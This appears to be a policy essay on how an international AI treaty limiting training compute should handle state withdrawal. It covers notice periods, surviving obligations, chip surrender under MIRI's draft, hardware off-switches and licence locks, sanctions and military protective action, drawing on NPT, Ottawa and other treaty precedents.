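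Trump could also have left the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention. Helfer quotes the rule that a party that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement. The convention's own waiting period had ended long before, so the United States could have been out of both in a year. The administration did not do this, but the drafters of an AI agreement should not assume that a government will overlook such a route. If they put a compute limit in a protocol under a broader AI treaty, both texts need the same exit terms.

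The waiting period was already over when Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement a second time. The United Nations received the American notice on 27 January 2025, a week after the inauguration, and the United States left on 27 January 2026. That month the administration announced that it would also leave the parent convention, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

A one-year notice period can still outlast a government. In July 2020 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, and Biden cancelled it in January 2021. Four months' notice would have run out in November, before he took office. If a president gave notice on a random day of a four-year term, the chance of the term ending before the notice period would be one in four for twelve months' notice and one in twelve for four months'. But presidents choose the day, and one who is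 determined to leave will give notice early. China's leaders do not face elections of this kind, so a long notice period would give the United States more chances than China to reverse a withdrawal.

### Finke's four months

Finke argues that the notice period should let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has the chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes that the limit is about as much computation as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, and so recommends four months, the fastest construction time so far, rather than the twelve months of the fastest gigawatt-scale plan.

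The calculation leaves out the time members need to discover that an outsider has started to build. Suppose they find out after two months and give notice at once. The table counts months from the day the outsider starts to build.

| Outsider's building time | Outsider can start training | Member is free after 4 months' notice | Member is free after 12 months' notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 14 |
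| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 14 |

With four months' notice, a member is two months late in the bad case and six months early in the other case. A well-equipped member could probably make up the two months. With twelve months' notice, a member is ten months late in the bad case, which is longer than the United States' lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months.

The result depends on where drafters set the compute limit. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets it at 10^24 FLOP, far below the limit Finke has in mind. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A thousand of these chips, running at half that speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. They would cost roughly $31 million at MIRI's own price and would fit into an existing data centre. An outsider that wanted only to match the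 members' permitted runs could therefore start within weeks, and no workable notice period would be short enough.

An outsider would need far more chips to get well ahead of the members. A run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 of the same chips for the same 23 days, and xAI says it built a cluster of that size in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. So an outsider trying to get far past the limit would need about four months to build the cluster, at the fastest speed any company has managed so far.

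Finke also explicitly assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, and that building times stay as they are. If members tracked chips worldwide, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If construction became faster, four months would be too long. A fixed period could go out of date within a year or two, so drafters might let the governing body revise it. But any proposal to lengthen the period would then tempt wavering members to give notice before the change took effect.

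### MIRI's twelve months

Scher and colleagues set the notice period at twelve months because the departing state's chips have to be removed under supervision before it leaves. This is meant to protect the remaining states, since a member that kept its data centres could start a forbidden training run as soon as it left, while one without them would first have to rebuild. The chips would already be in monitored facilities, which should make removal quicker, but a country with a large AI industry would still have a lot of equipment to hand over.

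Without that removal, twelve months' notice would delay a departing state less than it seems, because the state could spend the year preparing. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is also twelve months, so a government could start building one the week it gave notice and have it ready the day it left the agreement. The United States used its six months' notice under the ABM Treaty in much the same way.

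Each proposal handles poorly the situation the other is designed for. Under MIRI's terms, a member that faces a fast-growing outsider cannot leave to compete, because it would have to give up its chips first. It would depend on the coalition to stop the outsider, or on the other members agreeing to raise the limit for everybody. Scher and colleagues accept this, since they want nobody to compete. Finke's terms work equally well for a member that leaves to defend itself and one that leaves to win, and the other members have only four months to respond. Finke also assumes that they cannot switch off the departing member's chips, so their obvious response is to leave as well.

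The timing of those second departures could matter a great deal. If the United States gave four months' notice on 1 March and China took two months to decide to do the same, the United States would be free on 1 July and China on 1 September. If the two were evenly matched in AI, that two-month head start might be decisive. Drafters could remove it by letting any member leave on the same day as the first one to give notice. The agreement would then collapse faster once a leading state decided to go, but that state would gain less by going first.

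A treaty could also contain both periods, with four months for a member responding to an outsider and twelve months plus removal of chips for everyone else. Somebody would then have to decide which period applied. A departing state that judged its own case would choose the shorter one. If the other members had to confirm the threat by a vote, a rival could block a justified exit, although the members could check whether the foreign data centre existed and how large it was.

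### Notices that stop and start

North Korea was able to claim in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the NPT because the treaty has no rule for suspending a notice. An AI agreement could provide that a notice lapses when the state suspends or cancels it, and that any later notice restarts the full notice period and must include a new statement of reasons.

A state that can cancel its notice could give a new one on the first of every month and cancel each the day before it took effect. After the first year it would always be within about a month of a lawful exit, without ever having suspended anything. The treaty should therefore allow only one pending notice at a time and require an interval between a cancellation and the next notice. The interval should be short, because the right to cancel lets a government change its mind without losing face.

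The wording of the basic duty also matters. Under the NPT, a departing state "shall give notice" three months in advance, which leaves room for the argument, raised by Kirgis, that a state which breaks this promise might be out of the treaty anyway. Under the Ottawa convention, a withdrawal "shall only take effect" six months after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, receives the written notice, so a state that announces its immediate departure is still a member. Everybody can check the date on which the six months start, and a speech or press release does not start them.

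Inspections should continue throughout the notice period. This is already the default, but a state that is weeks from leaving has little reason to cooperate. Drafters could give it one by excluding from the notice period any day on which it refuses inspectors entry. A government that wanted to leave lawfully would then have to let them in. Such a clause would not have stopped North Korea, which expelled inspectors before it announced its withdrawal, but other governments would have had less to argue about, because under the treaty's terms its notice period would not have begun.

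### Leaving during a war

Some treaties on the conduct of war stop members from leaving during armed conflict, when they are most likely to want to. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, a denunciation normally takes effect after a year. If the state is already in a conflict when it gives notice, it must wait until peace has been concluded and the release and repatriation of protected people is over. Under the nuclear ban treaty and the Ottawa convention, a state that is in an armed conflict on the day its notice period ends stays in the treaty until the conflict ends.

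In 2025 five countries used the withdrawal rule in the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because the threat from Russia, which has never joined the convention, had grown. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five gave notice after votes in their parliaments.

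| Country | Notice received | Withdrawal took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Each of the five states may now produce, stockpile and lay anti-personnel mines again. They followed the procedure exactly, and because of the public debate the other members had about nine months' warning of the first departures instead of six. Finke's clause is meant to allow exits like these, by members that left because of what an outsider was doing. The five left close together, but they were all worried about the same neighbour.

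All five feared an invasion but were at peace, so the wartime rule did not delay them. Ukraine, also a member, had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022, so any notice it gave would have had no effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension.

A similar rule in an AI agreement would have the same weakness, since a government that thinks a forbidden model could save it from defeat is unlikely to wait for a peace treaty. The rule would also apply more often than drafters might expect. The United States was at war with Iran for part of 2026, and under the Ottawa wording an American notice that ran out during the fighting would not have taken effect until the fighting stopped. Under the Geneva wording, a government planning a war could give notice first and leave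 the treaty a year later, even in the middle of the fighting. The Ottawa wording prevents this, but an enemy that attacked in the last week of the notice period could keep a peaceful state in the treaty for as long as the war went on.

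## Obligations that continue after a state has left

A departing state stops being a party when its notice period ends. Under the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, it no longer has to perform the treaty from that day, but its departure does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created earlier by carrying the treaty out. The state still owes any money it owed to the treaty's governing body, and it remains liable for any breach it committed as a member.

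Holding a former member liable for old breaches would achieve little under a compute limit. Suppose a state secretly trained a forbidden model in 2029 and lawfully left the agreement in 2031. The other members could demand reparation and argue that this includes deleting the model. But by then the state would be free to train another, so having to delete the first would set it back only by some time and computing power.

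Drafters can change the default, because Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. A surviving obligation is a duty that still binds a state after its withdrawal takes effect. Some duties survive even if the treaty does not say so, because they also exist in customary law. For example, customary law would still prohibit a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention from using chemical weapons in war. No customary rule limits AI training, so members of an AI agreement could rely only on the surviving obligations they had written into it.

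### Safeguards that end with membership

No obligations under the NPT survive a state's withdrawal. The IAEA's safeguards agreements with the treaty's non-nuclear members follow a standard text of 1971, and Article 26 of North Korea's agreement keeps it in force for as long as the country is a party to the NPT. When North Korea left the agency in 1994, it remained in the treaty, so the agreement and the agency's right to inspect continued. If its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 was valid, the agreement ended on the same day, and so did the agency's right to inspect the reactor, the plutonium plant and the 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon. North Korea had produced those rods while it was a party to the treaty, under a promise of peaceful use.

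The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) still describes the withdrawal as "legally contested", which gives the agency some grounds for claiming that the agreement is in force. It would have weaker grounds against a state that left with proper notice. Iran's safeguards agreement has the same duration clause, so a valid Iranian withdrawal would end the agency's right to ask what became of Iran's enriched uranium, including the roughly 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent that the agency estimated Iran held when Israel attacked in June 2025.

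The IAEA already knew how to write safeguards that last longer. Outside the NPT, it concludes agreements covering particular reactors or shipments, and since the 1970s it has normally written these to stay in force for as long as the equipment or material remains usable. India, Pakistan and Israel have agreements of this type. North Korea also had one from 1977, for a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. North Korea's full safeguards agreement suspended it, so it arguably revived when the full agreement lapsed, but it did not cover the plutonium plant.

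Lawyers can argue that Article 70 by itself keeps peaceful-use obligations in force after a state leaves, because a state that obtained nuclear technology by promising to use it peacefully created a "legal situation" that outlasts its membership. Others can reply that admitting inspectors every year is continuing performance, from which Article 70 releases a departing state. The second argument seems closer to the wording, and the governments that asked for new rules after 2003 were evidently not content to rely on Article 70 alone.

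### Proposals to reform withdrawal from the NPT

The parties to the NPT review the treaty every five years and by custom adopt conclusions only by consensus. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) describes what governments proposed at the 2005 review conference, the first after North Korea's departure. A panel of former leaders and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General had made similar proposals shortly before. The Security Council included versions of all these proposals in Resolution 1887 of September 2009.

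| Proposal | Backers in 2004 and 2005 | Security Council in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council review of any notice | European Union, United States, UN panel | Undertook to address any notice without delay |
| Liability for past breaches | Japan, United States, UN panel | Affirmed it |
| Safeguards that outlive membership | European Union | Urged exporters to require them for whatever they supply |
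| Return of supplied equipment and material | European Union, Japan | Encouraged exporters to reserve a right to demand it |

The idea that other states should review a withdrawal predates the NPT. Under the British and American draft of the 1963 test ban, a state that wanted to leave could have requested a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, preferred a general formula based on national sovereignty, and negotiators dropped the conference from the text. After 2003 the European Union wanted the NPT's parties to call the Security Council the "final arbiter" and to affirm that a withdrawal could, in a given case, threaten international peace. If the Council makes such a finding, the UN Charter lets it order sanctions or force. The UN panel proposed that any notice of withdrawal should prompt an immediate check on whether the departing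 state had complied with the treaty.

The United States supported a prompt Council meeting after any notice of withdrawal but told the same conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev, who had negotiated the treaty for the American and Soviet sides, thought this inconsistent with the American position in the 1960s. Russia wanted to make states more responsible for a decision to leave, but only through political measures that did not change the treaty's text.

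Holding a state liable for breaches it committed before leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met the least resistance, since Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already provides for it. Continuing safeguards after withdrawal would have changed much more. The European Union proposed that everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes, including facilities it had built itself, should stay under inspection and in peaceful use after it left. Bunn and Timerbaev agreed, even when the withdrawal threatened nobody, because the state had acquired those facilities while assuring the world that they were peaceful.

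Stricter rules would apply to anything the withdrawing state had acquired from another country. The European Union wanted the state to freeze it and then dismantle or return it under IAEA control. Japan asked supplier countries to secure a right of return in their own arrangements, as American law already required for American nuclear exports. A return rule does not cover what a country makes for itself, and North Korea had learned to mine uranium and build its own reactors and plutonium plant.

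Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, with Iran among the most insistent, objected to any new conditions on withdrawal. They argued that Article X already states the conditions for leaving and that adding more would in effect amend the treaty. They also resented new burdens on states that had renounced nuclear weapons while the five recognized nuclear powers kept theirs.

The 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance. The 2010 conference recorded that many states held a departing party responsible for earlier violations, and that numerous states thought suppliers could consider return clauses. Neither point was among the 64 actions the parties agreed on. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), no conference has agreed on an outcome since 2010.

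The 2026 NPT review conference was expected to return to the question of how to address withdrawal (United Nations, 2026). *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, which consists of eleven mostly European states, had included "discouraging withdrawal" in its full title. The conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused it. The conference's president had already cut a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme from the last draft, apparently because Russia objected. The next review conference will meet in 2031.

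The consensus rule let any state that might one day want to leave block measures that would make leaving more burdensome. The Security Council made some progress because it did not need every party's consent, and exporting countries can add conditions to their own contracts. This suggests that negotiators of an AI agreement should decide, before any state joins, which obligations will continue after withdrawal. Chip exporters could add return clauses to their sales contracts, but these would not restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

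### Treaties with longer tails

Some treaties bind former members for decades. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy. Under its sunset clause, Article 47, investments that exist when a withdrawal takes effect stay protected for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, so it remains exposed to claims until 2036. In 2017 the British oil company Rockhopper brought a case against Italy for refusing it an offshore oil permit, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons connected with one of the arbitrators. Britain left in April 2025, so its 20 years will end in April 2045.

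The clause works because the investors it protects can enforce it. They can take a former member to arbitration and, if they win, try to seize the state's commercial assets in other countries. To get around this, the European Union and 26 of its member states declared in June 2024 that investors from one EU country could not use the treaty, including its sunset clause, against another EU country. Most arbitrators had rejected the legal argument behind this declaration in earlier cases, and the declaration does not affect investors from outside the EU.

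A former member of an AI agreement would face no such claimants. The other governments would suffer the harm, and they would need a tribunal with continuing authority over the state and some asset that the tribunal could reach. They would also want an order requiring it to stop, since compensation would be a poor substitute if the state had gained a decisive lead.

The International Criminal Court has the clearest surviving claim over a state's conduct before withdrawal. Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a state that withdraws remains bound by obligations that arose during its membership, and its withdrawal does not affect any matter the Court was already considering when the withdrawal took effect. The Philippines' withdrawal has tested the scope of these rules.

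In February 2018 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court opened a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal the following month and left the Court on 17 March 2019. Judges did not authorize a full investigation until September 2021, and they limited it to acts committed before the withdrawal took effect. Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late, because a prosecutor's preliminary examination is not a matter under consideration by the Court. Two of the five appeal judges had accepted a similar argument from the Philippine government in 2023. Pre-trial judges rejected Duterte's argument in October 2025. His lawyers appealed, and in February 2026 the Court held a hearing on the charges against him.

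Burundi's departure caused less argument on this point, because judges authorized an investigation there two days before the withdrawal took effect. An AI agreement could avoid a dispute like the Philippine one by defining when an inquiry begins. If one member's written request for an inspection were enough to open an inquiry, a state under suspicion could not avoid it by leaving before the governing body voted.

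The Philippine case also shows that the effect of a surviving obligation depends heavily on who governs the former member. The government rejected the Court's authority for years after the withdrawal, but it arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague in March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The duty still applied when the government found it convenient to honour. A surviving duty to limit AI might similarly give a later government a legal reason to stop a programme, but a forbidden model could do its damage long before then.

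### What MIRI's draft requires of a departing state

Scher and colleagues try to deal with the danger before the state leaves. Under paragraph 3 of their Article XV, a withdrawing state must spend the twelve-month notice period helping the other members certify that it will afterwards be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must remove from its territory, under their supervision, its covered chip clusters (those above 16 H100-equivalents) and assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment, and place them under control approved by the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, or else make them permanently inoperable. Under paragraph 4, a former member remains subject to protective action, including force, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

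Scher and colleagues write that their demands on the departing state go beyond those they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The closest example is the European Union's proposal for the NPT, which would have let a departing state keep the facilities it had built itself, subject to inspection. The parties never adopted it. Scher and colleagues also admit that it is hard in practice to make leaving difficult, since North Korea accepted sanctions in order to have its weapons.

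The precedent cited for leaving former members exposed to force is the set of sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it withdrew from the NPT. The comparison is weak because the Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, not the NPT. The proposed AI body would have only the powers its members had granted it, so its authority over a former member would depend on what that state accepted when it joined. States that never joined would have accepted nothing, but the draft authorizes protective action against them too.

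Under this clause a state could leave the organization but would remain subject to most of the restrictions. It would no longer have to admit inspectors, allow interviews with its researchers, contribute to the budget or follow the Council's decisions. But its hardware limit would become stricter than a member's. Members may own large clusters in monitored facilities and use them to run existing models, while a state that had left could keep only small ones. Scher and colleagues intend this, explaining in their notes to the article that a state that withdraws forgoes the right to AI infrastructure and must negotiate separately for better terms.

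In the invented example used earlier, a state near the frontier left when its chance of winning the race was above 25 per cent. Without large clusters or the factories to replace them, its chance would be close to zero, and the right to leave would be worth almost nothing. That helps if the aim is to prevent defection, but it also removes one reason to join for a state that wanted the option of leaving later.

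The clause would also penalize harmless members. If South Korea left because the Council kept overruling it, for example, it would have to give up or disable the advanced production lines of Samsung and SK Hynix, which also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. The two firms together employ about 310,000 people, according to figures from Scher and colleagues. A country without a chip industry would lose less, but the 16-chip threshold is so low that the clause would probably take computing clusters from its universities and hospitals.

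Article XV of the draft requires a withdrawing state to give notice and co-operate, but it does not make withdrawal conditional on certification that the state's chips have been removed. A state that did nothing during the twelve-month notice period would be in breach, but it could still claim to have left with all its chips. The drafters could provide that a withdrawal takes effect only when the notice period has ended and the other members have certified the removal. This would give the members a veto over departure, and a hostile member could keep a co-operative state in by refusing to certify. Having an outside panel of technical experts certify the removal by a fixed deadline might reduce that risk.

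Irreversible steps also conflict with the right to cancel a notice. A government that destroyed its clusters in the second month and changed its mind in the tenth would have needlessly ruined an industry. The treaty could require the state to move its chips into supervised storage first, and to destroy them or send them abroad only in the final weeks of the notice period. Early storage would also mean that a state that gave notice merely to extract concessions, as North Korea did in 1993, would lose the use of its chips while it bargained.

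### Whether a state would sign

Governments have been wary of giving up a usable exit from security treaties. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that in 1963 American negotiators thought the Senate might reject the test ban without a right to withdraw, because China was not expected to join and might soon test a weapon. China did test one in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty. By approving MIRI's terms, the Senate would give up a usable exit, because an American government that withdrew to respond to a rival would first have to surrender the means to respond.

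The Energy Charter Treaty is weak evidence that states will accept obligations that last long after they withdraw. Dozens of states agreed to 20 years, but the rich countries among them joined mainly to protect their own companies abroad, and few expected to be sued. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would know from the start that they had the most to hand over.

The United States and China would each be safer if the other could not leave with its clusters intact. Agreement would then depend on practical details, such as who takes custody of the chips. The Executive Council would begin with only those two members, so if the United States left, China would share in deciding where American chips went. Article XV does not suspend a departing state's seat on the Council. If the Council had to approve the destination by consensus, as it must approve a challenge inspection, one member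 could block every proposal, and the departing state could comply only by destroying its chips.

States would more readily sign an agreement with a milder surviving obligation. The departing state could keep its clusters in monitored facilities for, say, ten years, run only permitted models on them and continue to admit inspectors. This would apply the European Union's nuclear proposal to chips. It would suit a country that left over money or voting rights, but would give little protection against one that wanted to race, which could expel the inspectors and start training within days. Drafters could combine the two approaches by requiring surrender only from states with more than a certain amount of computing power, although the agreement most needs those states to sign.

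### Knowledge and model weights

A departing state can hand over its chips, but it cannot return what it has learned. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are nearly as hard to recover, because even if inspectors watched the state erase its copies, they could not show that no others existed.

Restricting chips limits what a state can do with the weights it keeps, since running a model also takes computing power, though far less than training one. A single H100 can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable model whose training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's cap. A former member could also do more training on the small clusters it was allowed to keep. At half speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, and about four years to reach the cap of 10^24. Better algorithms would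 shorten both times, so the knowledge a state takes with it would matter more the longer it had been out.

Drafters could limit how many copies of model weights exist when a state leaves. The agreement might require developers to store the weights of the most capable permitted models in encrypted form, in monitored facilities, with the keys divided among several members. A departing state would then lose access to any weights it had not already copied. The rule would have to apply from the first day of membership, and it would not affect models that companies had already published.

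Researchers' knowledge is harder still to control. While a state is a member, MIRI's draft tries to control it through interviews, monitoring of former AI researchers' jobs, and auditors inside high-risk organizations. These all need the co-operation of the researchers' home government. After the state withdraws, the coalition could still threaten protective action over forbidden research, but it would have lost its best means of detecting it.

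The remaining members could still offer researchers in the departed state a reason to emigrate or do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, and a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and suggest that a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so such a programme could be small. But a government determined to race could stop its researchers from travelling.

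A state's duty not to punish whistleblowers for reports made while it was a member should continue after it withdraws. The draft forbids members to retaliate against people who report violations and requires members to offer them asylum. Without a continuing duty, a researcher who had reported a secret training run could lose protection against reprisals at home when the withdrawal took effect. The duty would not burden an honest government, but the remaining members could do little for an informant still in the country.

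A state that leaves keeps the secrets it learned as a member. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body that runs the inspections passes everything it learns to the United States and China, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. If either left, it would still know in detail where every other member's chips were and how inspectors looked for hidden ones. A duty of confidentiality that survived withdrawal could forbid it to publish this information or pass it on, but no treaty could stop its intelligence services from using it.

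## Chip controls, sanctions and force against a state that leaves

MIRI's draft would oblige a departing state to hand over its chips during the notice period, but a state that broke this promise would leave with all of them. In their notes on the exit clause, Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they kept out of the draft:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's.
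- Factories could fit new AI chips with locks, so that the chips stop working unless several governments keep approving them.
- Members could place key infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

These devices would work even on a state that ignored the treaty. They would also give foreign governments power over an industry that each member regards as vital.

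### Off-switches

An off-switch could disable a departing state's large clusters within minutes of the other side's decision. The state would keep its buildings, power supply, engineers and stored model weights, so its breakout time would depend on how soon it could get new chips. The switch would not affect chip factories, so a state with its own advanced factories might recover in a year or two. A state that bought its chips from members would need another supplier, and there are few. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories in the world make all the processors for AI chips.

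Whether an agreement needs such a switch depends on how much governments want to win. Onni Aarne and James Petrie offer a test in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to defect wins. Defecting has the higher expected value when *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* is greater than 1. The table uses their value of 0.1 for *d*.

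| Value of winning (*W*) | Defecting pays if the chance of winning (*p*) is above |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

Aarne and Petrie expect *p* to stay fairly close to 0.5 if the other side notices quickly and resumes its own work. At their preferred *W* of 1.5, a government would then stay even without an off-switch. A government that valued winning more, with *W* at 3, would leave unless something pushed *p* below 0.37, which an off-switch probably would. They think *W* could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a government that always wanted more territory and resources.

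### Licences that several governments renew

An off switch works only if the command reaches the chips. A licence avoids this problem because the chips stop or slow down unless someone renews it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold a similar product that lets customers unlock extra features of a processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that expire after a set amount of computation instead of on a set date.

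A defecting state can keep using its chips until their licences expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first versions and longer ones, such as three months, later. A hundred thousand H100 chips at half speed perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, four times MIRI's cap. If a state expelled its inspectors the day after a three-month renewal, it could perform nearly 400 times the cap before the chips stopped. Licences measured in computation instead of time would reduce this amount. A state that left lawfully would not have this extra time, because the others could set its last licence to expire on the day it left.

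Once the licences had expired, the state would need chips without locks, as it would if an off-switch had disabled its chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unlocked ones, but the others would have time to react.

The effect on a departing state also depends on how many governments must sign a renewal. For example, the United States, China and the European Union might each hold a key.

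| Signatures needed | Can the others stop a key holder that leaves? | Who could shut down a key holder's chips in an unrelated quarrel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Yes, either of them alone | Either of the other two alone |
| Any two | Yes, if both refuse | The other two together |
| Any one | No, it can sign for itself | Nobody |

Aarne and Petrie discuss the loosest rule, under which all the key holders would have to agree before anybody's chips stopped, as a protection against abuse. But it would also remove the restraint on the states most likely to race. Requiring any two signatures is a compromise that needs a third key holder. If only the United States and China held keys, a one-signature rule would let either shut down the other's chips, and a two-signature rule would let neither do so without the other's consent.

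### Data centres in third countries

Siting infrastructure abroad requires no new chip technology. A state that left would lose whatever the host seized as soon as the host cut the power and posted guards. It would then have to rebuild at home. At the speeds Finke cites, the data centre would take four to twelve months, plus any time needed to get chips.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal is a rough precedent. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and took most of its centrifuges out of service. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, Iran built up a new stockpile at home.

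The arrangement depends on a small host country's willingness to seize American or Chinese property against the wishes of a great power. Members would also have to move nearly all their chips there, because a state that kept 100,000 of its million chips at home could still reach MIRI's cap in about six hours.

### What the technology can do now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated chips that run only approved work as moderately feasible and two to five years away. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version, a secure processor added to existing chips, in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical".

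The main difficulty with on-chip controls is that the chips' owner may be a government determined to defeat them. Scher calls such controls something like a gold standard but thinks current chips are not secure enough for this use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that the next generation won't be secure enough either, and warns that fixing a security flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

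*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sturdier design, with thousands of separate security blocks spread across each chip. It also acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer to displace older chips. Outsiders would have to examine the chip's design, manufacturing and key handling before they could trust the off-switch. A faulty block could also stop a chip doing permitted work.

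Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often make up for missing technology. That holds for checking a member's compliance, but a state that has left can send the inspectors home. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to do without dependable switches or licences.

### Reputation as the main restraint

Finke plans for this situation by relying mainly on reputation, whereas some other proposals assume that members will hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other. It is uncertain whether they will, and a government that expected a decisive lead might decide that it would soon need no partners. Reputation would restrain a lawful exit even less than a breach, because a state that follows the exit clause does not violate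 the agreement.

### Lost benefits and sanctions

The remaining members could also withhold the benefits of membership. An earlier MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, gives the freedom to make and own chips without provoking a response as a reason to join. It also suggests that members could stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres or using their AI models online. Losing this access would hurt a country that depended on foreign computing power but would hardly matter to one with its own frontier AI industry.

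Members could also cut off chip exports, although some chips get past such controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that smuggling is apparently widespread and that Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets for China.

Sanctions work slowly, if they work at all, and a state near the frontier might need only months to finish a forbidden model. Broad sanctions on the United States or China would also badly hurt the countries imposing them, so the threat is most credible against middle-sized states.

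### Article XII: cyber and military action

Article XII of MIRI's draft goes further, authorizing "Protective Actions" against members, former members and states that never joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may act when it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, or imminently intends to. Leaving the agreement is not itself a ground for such action.

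The article sets these limits:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Those acting must minimize harm to civilians and essential services where practical.
- They may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources.
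- They must publicly explain the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security permits.
- They must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant assets, or they themselves decide that the threat has passed.

The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective action against the offender.

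A review held after a strike cannot undo it. The Council's first two members, the United States and China, are also the states best able to carry out a strike. If the Council decided these cases by consensus, as it does for challenge inspections, either country could block a finding against itself.

A member can also raise a concern before anyone acts. The state in question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

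The threat of force is also weakest against the United States and China, where the danger is greatest. The draft's precedents include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so covert sabotage is the more believable threat there.

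### Whether the UN Charter allows it

Scher and colleagues base Article XII of MIRI's draft on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter otherwise forbids states to use force unless the Security Council authorizes it. Some governments and lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, however, and the state doing it may not intend to harm anybody. The draft requires only that the development work be imminent, so a strike could come long before any attack or accident.

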